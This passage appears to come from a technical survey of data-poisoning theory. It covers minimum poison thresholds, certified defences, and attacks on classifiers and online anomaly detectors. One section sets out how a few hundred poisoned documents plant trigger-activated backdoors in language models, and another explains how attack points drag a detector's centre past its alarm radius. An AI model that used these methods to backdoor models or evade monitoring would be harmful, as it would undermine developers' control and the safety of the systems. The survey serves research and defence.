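Lu and colleagues extended their threshold from two-class linear models to models with any number of classes and to neural networks. Both extensions take the inner product of the balance equation with the target's weights, the same step that gave 0.2785 for logistic regression. For a network, the result is still a lower bound, but it can be far below the true minimum.

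### The threshold for c classes

A linear model with c classes has a list of weights wₖ for each class k and gives that class the score hₖ = wₖ·x. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(hₖ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ). The cross-entropy loss on an example with label y is −log p_y. With two classes, this is the logistic loss.

On one example, the gradient for the weights of class k is (pₖ − 1)·x if k is the label and pₖ·x otherwise. Multiplying each gradient by the matching weights and adding over the classes gives

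Σₖ pₖhₖ − h_y

This is the average score, weighted by the model's own probabilities, minus the score of the labelled class. If w* now stands for all the target's weights together, w*·g is the mean of this quantity over the clean data.

When w*·g is positive, the poison has to make the quantity negative, so the labelled class must score above the average. Lu and colleagues show that the push is strongest when all the wrong classes tie. If the label leads each of them by s, the example contributes

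−s·(c − 1) / (eˢ + c − 1)

A larger lead increases s but reduces the probability left for the wrong classes. Setting the derivative to zero gives (s − 1)eˢ = c − 1, and substituting this back shows that the largest push is s − 1. Lambert's function W(z) is the number u that satisfies u·eᵘ = z. Dividing both sides of the condition by e gives (s − 1)eˢ⁻¹ = (c − 1)/e, so s − 1 is W((c − 1)/e) and the threshold is

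τ(c) = max( w*·g / W((c − 1)/e), 0 )

| Classes c | Largest push W((c − 1)/e) | Lead s at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2785 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.101 | 2.10 |
| 200 | 3.147 | 4.15 |
| 1,000 | 4.42 | 5.42 |

The push grows with the number of classes because the wrong classes can have a large total probability even when the label is much more probable than any one of them.

Suppose 1,000 clean examples fall evenly into ten classes, and each class has its own feature, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for other examples. The target model gives each class a weight of −1 on its own feature and 0 on the rest, so it ranks the true class last on every clean example. In this case w*·g is 0.961, and the attacker needs at least 873 poison points. An attack with 880 points works, using 88 per class, each with its label's feature set to about −1.9 and the others to 0. The two-class constant would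 give 3,451, which cannot be a lower bound because 880 points are enough. If features must lie between 0 and 1, the label's score under the target can exceed the other classes' scores by at most 1, and the minimum rises to 1,251.

### Is the many-class threshold exact?

For more than two classes, Lu and colleagues prove only that a ratio below τ(c) is too small. The gradients have to cancel for every feature and every class, which makes 7,840 equations on MNIST, with its 784 pixels and ten classes, but τ(c) tests only a single weighted sum of them. Copies of one example are usually no longer enough. The poison needs at least as many distinct examples as the rank of the clean gradient when it is arranged as a table with one column per class. With ten classes, that rank can be nine.

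If features are unlimited, however, the threshold is sharper than they claim. When two classes tie for the highest score on an example, far ahead of the rest, and its label is one of the two, the average score almost equals the label's score. The example then contributes almost nothing to the sum that τ(c) tests. Its gradient still grows with the size of its features, so a tiny amount of such poison can cancel a large leftover gradient.

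Suppose the model has no bias and the differences between the classes' weight lists are linearly independent, which requires at least c − 1 features. Then these tied examples cover every direction except the one that τ(c) measures, so any ratio above τ(c) is enough if points can have fractional weights.

This argument fails when features are limited, because the tied examples cannot be arbitrarily large. The threshold can then be far too low. In the earlier two-feature example, τ gave 19 points, but the attacker needed at least 506.

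### From the last layer to the whole network

A classification network usually ends in a linear layer, which scores the features φ(x) that the earlier layers compute from an input x. A target network is reachable only if some permitted poison cancels the clean gradients in all layers at once. Lu and colleagues get a lower bound by checking this condition only for the last layer. The bound is τ(c) with φ(x) in place of x, and computing it requires only the target's scores on the clean data.

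This check leaves out most of what makes a network hard to steer. The attacker chooses images, not features, and there may be no image with the features that the last layer requires. The weights in earlier layers have to balance too, but in a network with ReLU activations and no biases, repeating the calculation on an earlier layer gives nothing new, because scaling any one layer multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Lu and colleagues said in their *ICML 2023 rebuttal* that the bound for networks is valid but not necessarily tight.

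The bound also assumes that training ends where the gradient is zero, but developers often stop after a fixed number of passes through the data, when the gradient may be small but not zero. If a network already classifies all its training data correctly and has no weight penalty, larger scores always lower its loss, so it never reaches a zero gradient.

If there is a weight penalty, the norm caps for linear models carry over to a network's last layer. Projecting the penalised balance equation gives C‖w*‖² ≤ W((c − 1)/e), where w* is the last layer's weights. For ten classes and C = 0.0005, their norm can be at most 47. No dataset can give a zero training gradient at a network whose last layer exceeds this cap, whatever its earlier layers are.

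The last-layer check cannot guarantee that a network's predictions are safe from poisoning, though. As with a linear model, an attacker can scale down the last layer of any harmful network without changing its predicted labels, which makes the lower bound zero or arbitrarily close to it. The rescaled network may still be hard to reach, but this bound cannot prove that it is.

### Experiments on image classifiers

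Lu and colleagues tested logistic regression and two small networks on MNIST. They also tested two deep image networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small colour photographs) and a ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet (200 classes). On clean data, the ResNet-18 was 94.95% accurate and the ResNet-34 was 66.65% accurate.

Lu and colleagues made each target by changing a clean model's weights in the direction that increases its loss. They limited the relative size of the change to 100% for logistic regression and 50% for the two MNIST networks. At 100%, the MNIST networks would have lost 67 and 86 points of accuracy, but targets that do more damage also have higher thresholds. They then ran Gradient Canceling and retrained each model from scratch on the combined data.

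The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The last column gives the valid lower bound τ(c) for the exact target, calculated by dividing the published two-class figures by 3.95 for ten classes and by 11.3 for 200 classes.

| Model | Target itself | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | Poison at two-class τ | Two-class τ | τ(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 | 115% | 29% |
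| MNIST, fully connected | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 248% | 63% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 98% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 129% | 33% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 108% | 10% |

Gradient Canceling did far more damage than TGDA, as it did on logistic regression. At 3% poison, TGDA lowered accuracy by only 5.54 points on the ResNet-18 and 4.42 points on the ResNet-34.

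Lu and colleagues report the two-class τ because they found it much more indicative than τ(c). Poison at that ratio did damage within two points of the target's in every case. But the two-class τ isn't a proven bound for ten or 200 classes, and one of their experiments shows that it can be too high. They used as a target a logistic regression that TGDA had produced with as much poison as clean data, and calculated a threshold of 233%. TGDA had already produced that model at a ratio of 100%, so 233% cannot be a minimum if training had converged. The ten-class constant gives 59%, which is consistent with the 100% result.

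The two-class figure may reflect what Gradient Canceling can find more than what is possible. For the logistic regression in the table, the argument about tied examples implies that any ratio above 29% is enough if pixel values are unlimited and the model has no bias. Even at a ratio of 100%, Gradient Canceling fell almost four points short of the target's damage.

Much of the damage also occurs well below either threshold. With 3% poison, less than a tenth of the proven minimum for its target, the ResNet-18 lost 63% as much accuracy as its target does. The convolutional network lost 81% as much at a ratio of 10%, when the minimum for its target is 25%. If training converged, none of these attacks can have produced the exact target, but they caused much of the same loss in accuracy without it. In the *ICML 2023 rebuttal*, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a similar drop in accuracy may be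 possible below the threshold.

A matching loss of accuracy also does not show that retraining produced the target model. Even when the poison makes the training gradient zero at the target, a network can have many other sets of weights with zero gradient, and retraining from random weights may end at one of those.

Clipping the poison to the range of the clean images weakened the attack on the networks too. At 100% poison, the damage fell from 23.80 to 13.32 points for the convolutional network and from 12.05 to 6.53 for the fully connected one. A 100% ratio is above even the two-class τ for the convolutional network. Either no set of valid images produces that network's target model at this ratio, or clipping the finished poison is a poor way to find such a set.

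Shrinking the target model's parameters helped the attack on neural networks, as it did on logistic regression. Halving them lowered the two-class τ from 248% to 141% for the fully connected network and from 98% to 42% for the convolutional one. With 3% poison, the damage rose from 6.10 to 9.29 points for the fully connected network and from 9.55 to 12.03 points for the convolutional one.

### Predicting which test images are hard to attack

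Xu and colleagues use the threshold to predict, without running the attack, how hard it is to make a network assign one test image to a chosen wrong class.

Two measures of an attack's difficulty can be computed from the clean network. Both use the gradient of the network's loss on the test image, with the wrong class as the label. The first measure, δ, is the size of the smallest single step against this gradient that changes the prediction to the wrong class. The second is the threshold τ of the network after that step, which serves as a target model. Calculating τ for all nine wrong classes of a CIFAR-10 image takes about 30 seconds, while training a network for one attack can take well over an hour.

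Their formula has W(c − 1/e) where it should have W((c − 1)/e). For ten classes, this error would change the constant from 1.10 to 1.72 and make every threshold about a third too low. The order of the images would not change, since they all share the constant.

For the main test, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from 100 random starting points and recorded how often each test image received the right label over 40 passes through the data. From each class, they chose the 50 images labelled correctly most often and the 50 labelled correctly least often. They then tried to push each chosen image into each of the nine wrong classes on eight networks, for 72,000 attacks in total. Each attack replaced 1% of the training images with slightly altered copies that kept their correct labels.

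The training record alone was a good predictor of whether an attack would succeed. Attacks on plane images succeeded 94% of the time when the image had a poor record and 47% when it had a good one. But unlike τ, the record doesn't depend on which wrong class the attacker chooses. For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong class that was easiest to induce with the hardest. The easiest had a lower average τ for eight of the ten true classes, all but dogs and horses. For ships, the easiest wrong class had an average τ of 0.23% and a success rate of 93%, compared with 0.34% and 67% for the hardest.

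τ varied widely within each of the 20 groups, with a standard deviation larger than its mean. Still, when Xu and colleagues ranked images within the good-record and poor-record groups, τ and δ separated easy attacks from hard ones better than the record did.

Many attacks failed even though none of the group averages exceeded 0.34%, well below the 1% budget. So τ works here as a score for ranking images, and a failed attack usually doesn't mean that the budget was below the minimum. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these attacks, because they replace images instead of adding them, but this probably matters little at 1%. When Lu and colleagues replaced clean MNIST images at a 3% budget, the two networks lost 6.35 and 9.62 points, compared with 6.10 and 9.55 when they added poison.

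### Training only a new last layer

Developers often take a pretrained network, freeze it, and train only a new last layer for their own task. The features φ(x) stay fixed, so the learner is a linear model. Lu and colleagues note that their results apply directly, with φ(x) in place of x. With a convex loss, a zero gradient again means a minimum, and the clean and poison gradients have to cancel only in the last layer.

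Suya and colleagues' bound, which compares two models' losses, also applies. However, it requires the largest loss difference over all permitted images, which is hard to find when the images pass through a frozen network. A developer could instead let each feature vary freely within its possible range. This bound is valid but may be low.

Meeting the threshold is harder, since the attacker still has to find images that produce the required features.

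Xu and colleagues attacked a model of this kind. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The feature collision attack succeeded on 28.4% of the images with a poor training record and 1.2% of those with a good one. The stronger bullseye polytope attack succeeded on 94.7% and 49.8%, respectively. They report no thresholds for this experiment, so it does not test the bound in the setting where the theory fits best.

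### Why 250 documents can be enough for a language model

For a fixed target, an attack needs at least Nτ poison points, so doubling the clean data doubles this lower bound. Experiments on backdoors in language models seem to contradict this. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

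At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The minimum could still vary with size between 100 and 250, but that range is narrow given that the amount of clean text varied more than twentyfold. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share.

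In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors planted in pretraining can survive later training on clean data and succeed more often in larger models. Some effect remained when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. All their models trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the experiment does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the data grows. However, their lowest rate amounts to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

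A small example shows why a constant poison count is compatible with the threshold. Suppose a logistic regression has two features. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 only if a trigger is present. None of the N clean examples contains the trigger, and 73.1% of them are labelled +1, so training gives the first feature a weight of 1. The attacker adds ten examples with the trigger, nine labelled −1 and one labelled +1. Training then gives weights of 1 and −3.2, so the model predicts +1 without the trigger and −1 with it.

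Ten examples are enough whether N is a thousand or a billion, because the clean data don't affect the trigger's weight. The clean gradient at this target is zero, and so is τ. But the target that reverses the model's ordinary predictions, with weights −1 and 0, has a threshold of 166%, so the attacker needs about 1,660 poisoned points for every 1,000 clean ones.

A penalty can also make the number of examples a backdoor needs depend on N. With a fixed C, the total penalty on the trigger's weight grows with the dataset, so ten examples are eventually too few. If the developer instead keeps the total penalty K fixed, the required number stays about the same as N grows.

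Language models are much more complicated than this example. Models of different sizes have no parameter vector in common, so they share no fixed target, and training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. The example shows that the two results can both hold, but it doesn't explain why the count is near 250. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison by extra clean text.

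General damage to a language model depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share of the training text and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share. They also prove that if the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is well determined, a small share of poison moves the parameters in proportion to that share, and the loss on clean data typically rises with the square of the share. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so language models do not fit those assumptions exactly. Both results imply that a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the dataset grows, which helps an attacker who wants the model to seem normal until the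 trigger appears.

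## What can be guaranteed about every model reachable with a fixed number of poison points?

The bounds so far give the fewest poison points needed to reach one target model. A developer who expects at most m poison points would rather know every model an attacker could reach with them. In the earlier example of 100 numbers between −1 and 1 that average 0, m added points can move the mean to any value from −m/(100 + m) to m/(100 + m), but no farther.

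Researchers can't compute the exact set of reachable models for most learners, so they either compute a larger set that is certain to contain it or bound the harm directly. A guarantee that holds for the larger set also holds for every reachable model, but it can be too weak to be useful.

### Detectors with a moving centre

Some intrusion detectors summarise normal network traffic by its mean and raise an alarm at any point farther than a fixed radius from it. Traffic changes over time, so an online version updates the mean with every point it accepts and ignores the rest. An attacker whose malicious request lies outside the radius can send points inside it that move the mean towards the request.

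In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) measured the centre's movement in radii and called it the relative displacement, D. A request four radii from the centre gets through once the centre has moved three radii towards it.

In the mean example above, the attacker could only add numbers from a fixed interval, so the mean could never leave it. But the detector's permitted region moves with its centre, so each accepted point lets the next one lie farther out. An attacker who controls all the incoming data can eventually move the centre any distance, and the bounds show how many points that takes.

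The best attack point lies on the edge of the accepted region, one radius ahead of the centre. Suppose the detector starts with n clean points and keeps everything. The k-th attack point then moves the centre by 1/(n + k) of a radius, so after m points

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m) ≤ ln(1 + m/n)

Solving for m gives m ≥ n(e^D − 1). Kloft and Laskov credit this exponential bound to Nelson and Joseph, who analysed the detector in 2006.

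If the detector instead keeps its memory at n points, for instance by dropping a random old point whenever it accepts a new one, each attack point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius on average. The expected displacement after m attack points is therefore m/n radii.

| Displacement in radii | Fewest attack points, all data kept (n = 1,000) | Attack points, memory of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106 | 100 |
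| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 |
| 10 | about 22 million | 10,000 |

The difference comes from the attacker's own earlier points. If the detector keeps every point, these stay in the average, so each new point moves the centre less. By the time the centre has moved three radii, the detector holds about 20,000 points, and a new one moves the centre only a twentieth as far as the first did. A detector with a fixed memory discards old points, so every new one moves the centre by the same amount.

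Keeping all the data hardly helps against small displacements, as the first row shows. It also makes the detector slow to adapt to genuine changes in traffic, which is the purpose of updating it.

A sliding window, which drops the oldest point each time a new one arrives, is less secure than the table suggests. Its displacement grows in proportion to m, as it does under the other fixed-memory rules, which Kloft and Laskov treat as similar, but about twice as fast. The clean points that drop out lie behind the moving centre, so losing them pushes it further forward. After n attack points have replaced the whole clean set, the centre has moved about 1.72 radii instead of 1. From then on it moves about two radii per n points, because at that speed the newest point is one radius ahead of the centre, which is as far ahead as the attacker can place it.

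Kloft and Laskov found that the displacement still grew linearly when the detector dropped the old point nearest to the new one, even though this rule preserves variety in the memory. Their simulations used 100 stored points and 500 attack points, and the displacement grew faster in higher dimensions. They then attacked a detector trained on 250 real web requests, using exploits from 20 classes. The centre moved about half as fast as m/n, which is still fast enough for a practical attack.

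All of these results assume that every incoming point comes from the attacker. If the attacker supplies only a share λ of the traffic, the clean points pull the centre back. An attack point pushes it forward by 1/n of a radius, and a clean point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when λ = (1 − λ)·D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

λ/(1 − λ)

This is the poisoning ratio ρ. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The centre can move further in a single run, but the spread around the expected value shrinks as the memory grows.

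The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting clean points after its centre has moved. If it starts rejecting them, they pull the centre back less strongly. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores a safe version of the detector once its false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. If α is 1% and the attacker controls 5% of the traffic, the bound rises only to 0.063 radii. Limiting the attacker's share thus gives a much stronger guarantee than keeping all the data does.

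### Training with random noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a computation. A private learner adds random noise during or after training, so the same data can produce different models. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one item and any set S of models,

P(model from one set is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(model from the other set is in S)

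This ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the tolerance in earlier sections. A smaller ε means more privacy.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this property as a defence. Their attacker knows the data and the learner but not the noise it will draw, and can change, add or delete up to k items. Making those changes one at a time gives k + 1 training sets, each differing from the next in one item. Each change multiplies the probability of S by at most e^ε, so

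P(S after poisoning) ≤ e^(kε) · P(S on clean data)

If S is a region around the attacker's target, raising the trained model's probability of landing in S from p to q takes at least ln(q/p)/ε changes. With ε = 0.1, going from 1% to 50% takes at least 40 changes (39.1 rounded up). Going from 1% to 99% takes at least 79, because each change also can't reduce the probability of missing S by more than a factor of e^0.1.

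A region that has probability zero under the clean data therefore still has probability zero after any number of changes to the data. If the noise is continuous, every exact parameter vector has probability zero, so an attacker can at best get a model close to the target.

Ma and colleagues bound the expected value of an attack cost, such as half the squared distance between the trained model and the target. Changing k items cannot reduce this expected cost below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. With ε = 0.1, changing ten items can reduce it by at most 63%.

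Some private learners satisfy only a weaker condition, under which the probability can rise by an extra δ with each change. If δ is 0.001, the minimum falls from 40 items to 33. The bound also no longer rules out an expected cost of zero, which is impossible for a purely ε-private learner whose clean cost is positive.

Take the average of 100 numbers, half of them −1 and half of them 1. Overwriting one number moves the mean by at most 0.02, so adding Laplace noise with an average size of 0.2 gives ε = 0.1. On the clean data, the published value exceeds 0.8 with a probability of 0.92%. Under the bound, raising that probability to 50% takes at least 40 changes. Overwriting 40 of the −1s with 1s is enough, because it moves the mean to 0.8. No better bound can therefore follow from the privacy parameter alone. But an attacker who can only add numbers needs 400 of them to do the same, so the bound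 can be far too low for additions.

In the same example, privacy makes the learner's answer much less accurate, because the noise averages 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 10,000 numbers, noise of 0.002 would give the same privacy. Exceeding 0.8 half the time would then take 4,000 changes, because the probability of exceeding it without poisoning is so small. The count of 40 for going from 1% to 50% does not depend on the size of the dataset, but as the dataset grows, the models that have a 1% chance lie closer to the clean one.

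For classifiers, the noise can severely reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained private logistic regression on the medical records of 310 patients, with six features of total length at most 1, ε = 0.1 and a fixed total penalty of K = 10. They measured how well the attack worked but not how much accuracy was lost to the noise. A rough calculation suggests that the loss was large when the noise was added after training. Changing one record can move the trained weights by up to 2/K, or 0.2, and the standard noise for that amount has an average length of 6 × 0.2/0.1 = 12. By the norm cap derived earlier, no set of 310 records can produce weights longer than 2.94. The noise would therefore average about four times that limit, and the classifier would depend mostly on chance.

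The guarantee also weakens quickly as the attacker changes more items. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues altered 100 of 1,598 wine records so that a private ridge regression would rate a poor wine highly. With ε = 1, the bound allowed the attack cost to fall by a factor of up to e^100, which ruled out practically nothing. The attack reduced the cost substantially, but by much less than that. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attack may have been too weak, or that the bound is loose because it doesn't account for how the particular learner works.

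### Boxes around the parameters of a neural network

Differential privacy requires a change to training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses ordinary gradient training, which starts from some initial parameters and repeatedly moves them a small step against the average gradient of a batch of examples. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter as training runs. At each step, these limits form a box that contains every parameter vector the poisoned training run could have reached by that point.

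At the start, both limits equal the initial value. Suppose the attacker can alter up to n examples in each batch, changing their features and labels by limited amounts. One training step then goes as follows.

1. For each example in the batch, compute an interval that contains its gradient for every parameter vector in the current box. This accounts for poison in earlier batches.
2. Compute a wider interval for the case where the attacker has altered that example too.
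3. For each parameter, find the n examples whose intervals widen most, and use their wider intervals in the average.
4. Subtract the largest possible step from the lower limit, and the smallest possible step from the upper limit.

After the last step, the developer runs each test input through the network, using the whole box of parameter values instead of a single value for each parameter. If the lowest possible score of one class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction. The certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that pass this check and are classified correctly.

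When the attacker can add arbitrary examples, training has to clip each example's gradient to a maximum size. Otherwise a single example could have an unlimited effect and the box would be infinite.

The budget n applies to each batch. A developer who fears m poison points in the whole dataset has to allow for all m being in the same batch, so the method works best with large batches. The guarantee also covers only one particular training run. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) requires the initial parameters, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate to be the same with and without poison.

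### Why the boxes grow

Suppose the learner finds the mean of 100 numbers by gradient steps. All the clean numbers are 0, the attacker can replace ten of them with any values from −1 to 1, and the learner starts at 0. Each step moves w by a tenth of the gap between w and the mean of the data:

new w = w − 0.1·(w − mean)

The poisoned mean lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so w can never leave that range. The interval method gives a much larger one.

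| Steps | Width of the true range | Width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 23.3 |

The parameter w appears twice in the update, once as the old value and once inside the gradient. In real training both are the same number, so a large w produces a large gradient that reduces w. The interval method does not track this link, so it combines the highest old value with the lowest gradient, which no single w could produce. Each step therefore multiplies the existing width by 1.1, whereas real training multiplies it by 0.9. After 26 steps the box is wider than the whole interval from −1 to 1 and guarantees nothing.

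A neural network adds other sources of error. Step 3 chooses the n worst examples separately for each parameter, but a real attacker has to poison the same n examples for all of them. The intervals also tend to widen exponentially with the number of layers, and they are particularly loose for the loss used for multi-class classification. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

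Their experiments reflect these limits. They trained a network with one layer of 50 units to predict household electricity use, in batches of 10,000. Larger networks and higher learning rates loosened the bound on the error, while larger batches tightened it. On a two-dimensional classification problem, allowing five flipped labels produced roughly the same bounds as allowing small changes to the features of 200 examples.

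Sosnin and colleagues ran a more realistic test on retinal scans. They trained a network to separate normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out the rarest disease, then retrained its final layers in batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease and might be poisoned. The certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before retraining once the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or make small changes to the features of about 500. Beyond those budgets, the certificate could no longer guarantee that retraining had helped. An attack with 600 wrong labels might still fail, because the certificate gives only an upper limit on the damage.

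On the MNIST digits, Abstract Gradient Training gave a stronger guarantee against label flips than randomised smoothing, an older method that applied only to linear models, when there were few flips. Its guarantee was never stronger than that of Deep Partition Aggregation, another older method, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and predicts the class with the most votes. One poison point can affect only one part and so only one vote. If the leading class is ahead by more than 2m votes, m points cannot change the result. This argument doesn't depend on how training works, so the guarantee doesn't loosen from step to step. However, Deep Partition Aggregation requires training and storing many models, 3,000 in this comparison, each on a small fraction of the data. Abstract Gradient Training produces a single model and usually takes less than twice as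 long as normal training.

### Towards exact sets

A more detailed description of the reachable set can preserve the dependencies between variables that intervals lose. In the averaging example, a linear program that requires both copies of w to be equal gives the true range at every step.

*Abstract Gradient Training* extends the idea to neural networks. It treats the training run as a list of constraints on the initial parameters, the poisoned data, the scores and gradients at each step, and the parameter updates. The parameters that satisfy every constraint are exactly the ones that some permitted attack can produce. Computing exact bounds on these parameters is intractable for all but the simplest models, so Sosnin and colleagues consider three kinds of approximation. Boxes require the least computation. Polytopes (regions with flat sides) can capture links between parameters but require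 solving optimisation problems at each step. Mixed-integer constraints are the most precise and can describe a ReLU unit exactly, using a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. However, the resulting problems are NP-hard.

Even one training step is demanding to analyze. According to Sosnin and colleagues, earlier mixed-integer work by Lorenz and colleagues covered a single training iteration. The exact results from 2026 described earlier also use mixed-integer solvers, but only for linear models. Exact answers for a network of realistic size remain far off. Other work from 2026 provides certificates for particular kinds of attack or model. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors, and a paper by Gosch and colleagues addresses networks that learn from graphs.

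### Bounding the worst loss directly

In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues gave a certificate that bounds the loss across all target models at once. A developer who cares only about accuracy can therefore use it without knowing which parameters an attacker can reach.

In their setting, the attacker adds ρ poison points per clean point. The developer discards outliers, defined as examples outside a constraint set F, and then picks the model with the lowest total loss among those whose weights stay within a fixed size. The loss is convex and never negative.

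Let w be the model that training returns. Its average clean loss is at most

(average clean loss of w) + ρ·(average poison loss of w)

because the poison loss cannot be negative. Training chose w to minimise this sum, so any other permitted model v has a sum at least as large. The poison loss of v, in turn, cannot exceed its loss on the worst example in F. Therefore

clean loss of w ≤ (clean loss of v) + ρ·max over F of ℓ(v; x, y)

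The right-hand side does not depend on the poison, so any model v gives a limit on the damage any attack can do. The developer looks for the v with the lowest limit. The single-target bound of Suya and colleagues also compares the trained model with a rival, but it applies to only one target.

To find a good v, Steinhardt and colleagues start from some model, find the permitted example with the highest loss, take a gradient step that includes it, and repeat. These examples form the candidate attack mentioned earlier.

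Suppose 1,000 clean examples all have yx = 1, the classifier has one weight and uses the hinge loss, and F contains every example with |x| at most 1. The attacker adds 300 points, so ρ = 0.3. The model v = 1 has zero loss on the clean data, and its largest loss on any example in F is 2, at yx = −1. The certificate therefore limits the average clean loss to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no attack with 300 points can cause errors on more than 60% of the clean data.

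Here, 300 poison points cannot cause any clean loss, because the 1,000 clean examples outweigh them and keep the weight at 1 or above. If the attacker adds 300 examples with yx = −1, the combined loss reaches 0.6 per clean point, but all of it comes from the poison points. The limit on the damage is therefore very loose, even though the limit on the combined loss is exact. A tighter limit on the damage requires an argument about the particular data, such as the one Suya, Zhang and colleagues later gave for Gaussian data.

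The certificate also depends on assumptions about the data and the defence. The loss on fresh data has to be close to the loss on the clean training set, which requires enough clean examples for the number of features. Removing outliers must not discard clean examples that the model needs. The simplest version also requires a constraint set that the attacker cannot influence, such as one based on the true centre of each class. If a developer estimates the centres from poisoned data, the attacker can shift them so that the defence accepts worse examples, which is the same problem the online detector has.

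Steinhardt and colleagues found that MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish resisted attack under a simple defence of this kind. But on a dataset of IMDB film reviews, adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

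## Why do some datasets resist indiscriminate poisoning of linear models without any defence?

Poisoning does little damage on some datasets, even when the developer removes no outliers. In a 2023 study of which data distributions are robust, Suya and colleagues attacked linear SVMs on seven datasets, adding three poison points per 100 clean ones. The error rose by less than 3 percentage points on two pairs of MNIST digits, but by almost 32 on Enron, a collection of emails for training spam filters.

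They attribute most of the difference to how far apart the classes are relative to their spread, and how far out the attacker can place poison. They prove this exactly only for data with a single feature. For real datasets, the evidence is a loose bound and correlations.

### The same attacks, very different damage

Suya and colleagues ran four attacks on each dataset and kept the most damaging result. Two were the greedy model-targeted attack and the KKT attack described earlier. The third, the Min-Max attack, repeatedly adds the permitted example with the highest loss. The fourth, the influence attack, estimates how a small change to each poison point would affect the test loss, then moves the points to increase that loss.

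| Dataset | Clean error, SVM | Increase, SVM | Increase, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 |

The clean model's error rate does not reliably predict how much damage poisoning will do. For Filtered Enron, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails closest to the clean model's decision boundary. This nearly eliminated the clean errors, yet the attacks did as much damage as before. On Adult, the clean model misclassifies more than a fifth of the people, but poisoning raises the error rate by only about 3 percentage points.

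On Dogfish, the attacker could see the test images and tuned the poison to them, so the poisoned model got 31.8% of the test images wrong but only 6.5% of the training images. Suya and colleagues used both sets to get a fairer estimate of the error on fresh data. Dogfish would have looked almost as vulnerable as Enron if they had used only the test images.

The four attacks usually did similar damage on the same dataset. This is weak evidence that they are close to the maximum possible damage, because they could share a flaw and a much stronger attack may still appear, as Gradient Canceling did for the full MNIST dataset.

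### Defining the best possible attack

Suya and colleagues define an optimal attack to help tell whether a dataset is robust or the attacks tried on it are weak. For a given clean training set, the optimal attack is the permitted set of at most ρN poison points that gives the trained model the highest error on fresh data. They also define a version for distributions, in which the clean set is infinitely large and the attacker chooses a poison distribution and a poisoning ratio of up to ρ.

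The second version is easier to analyse, and their Theorem 4.3 connects the two. Suppose the average loss on the training set is within e of its true value for every model, the objective is strongly convex with constant b, and the error rate changes at most K times as fast as the parameters. Then the errors under the two optimal attacks differ by at most

2K·√(e/b)

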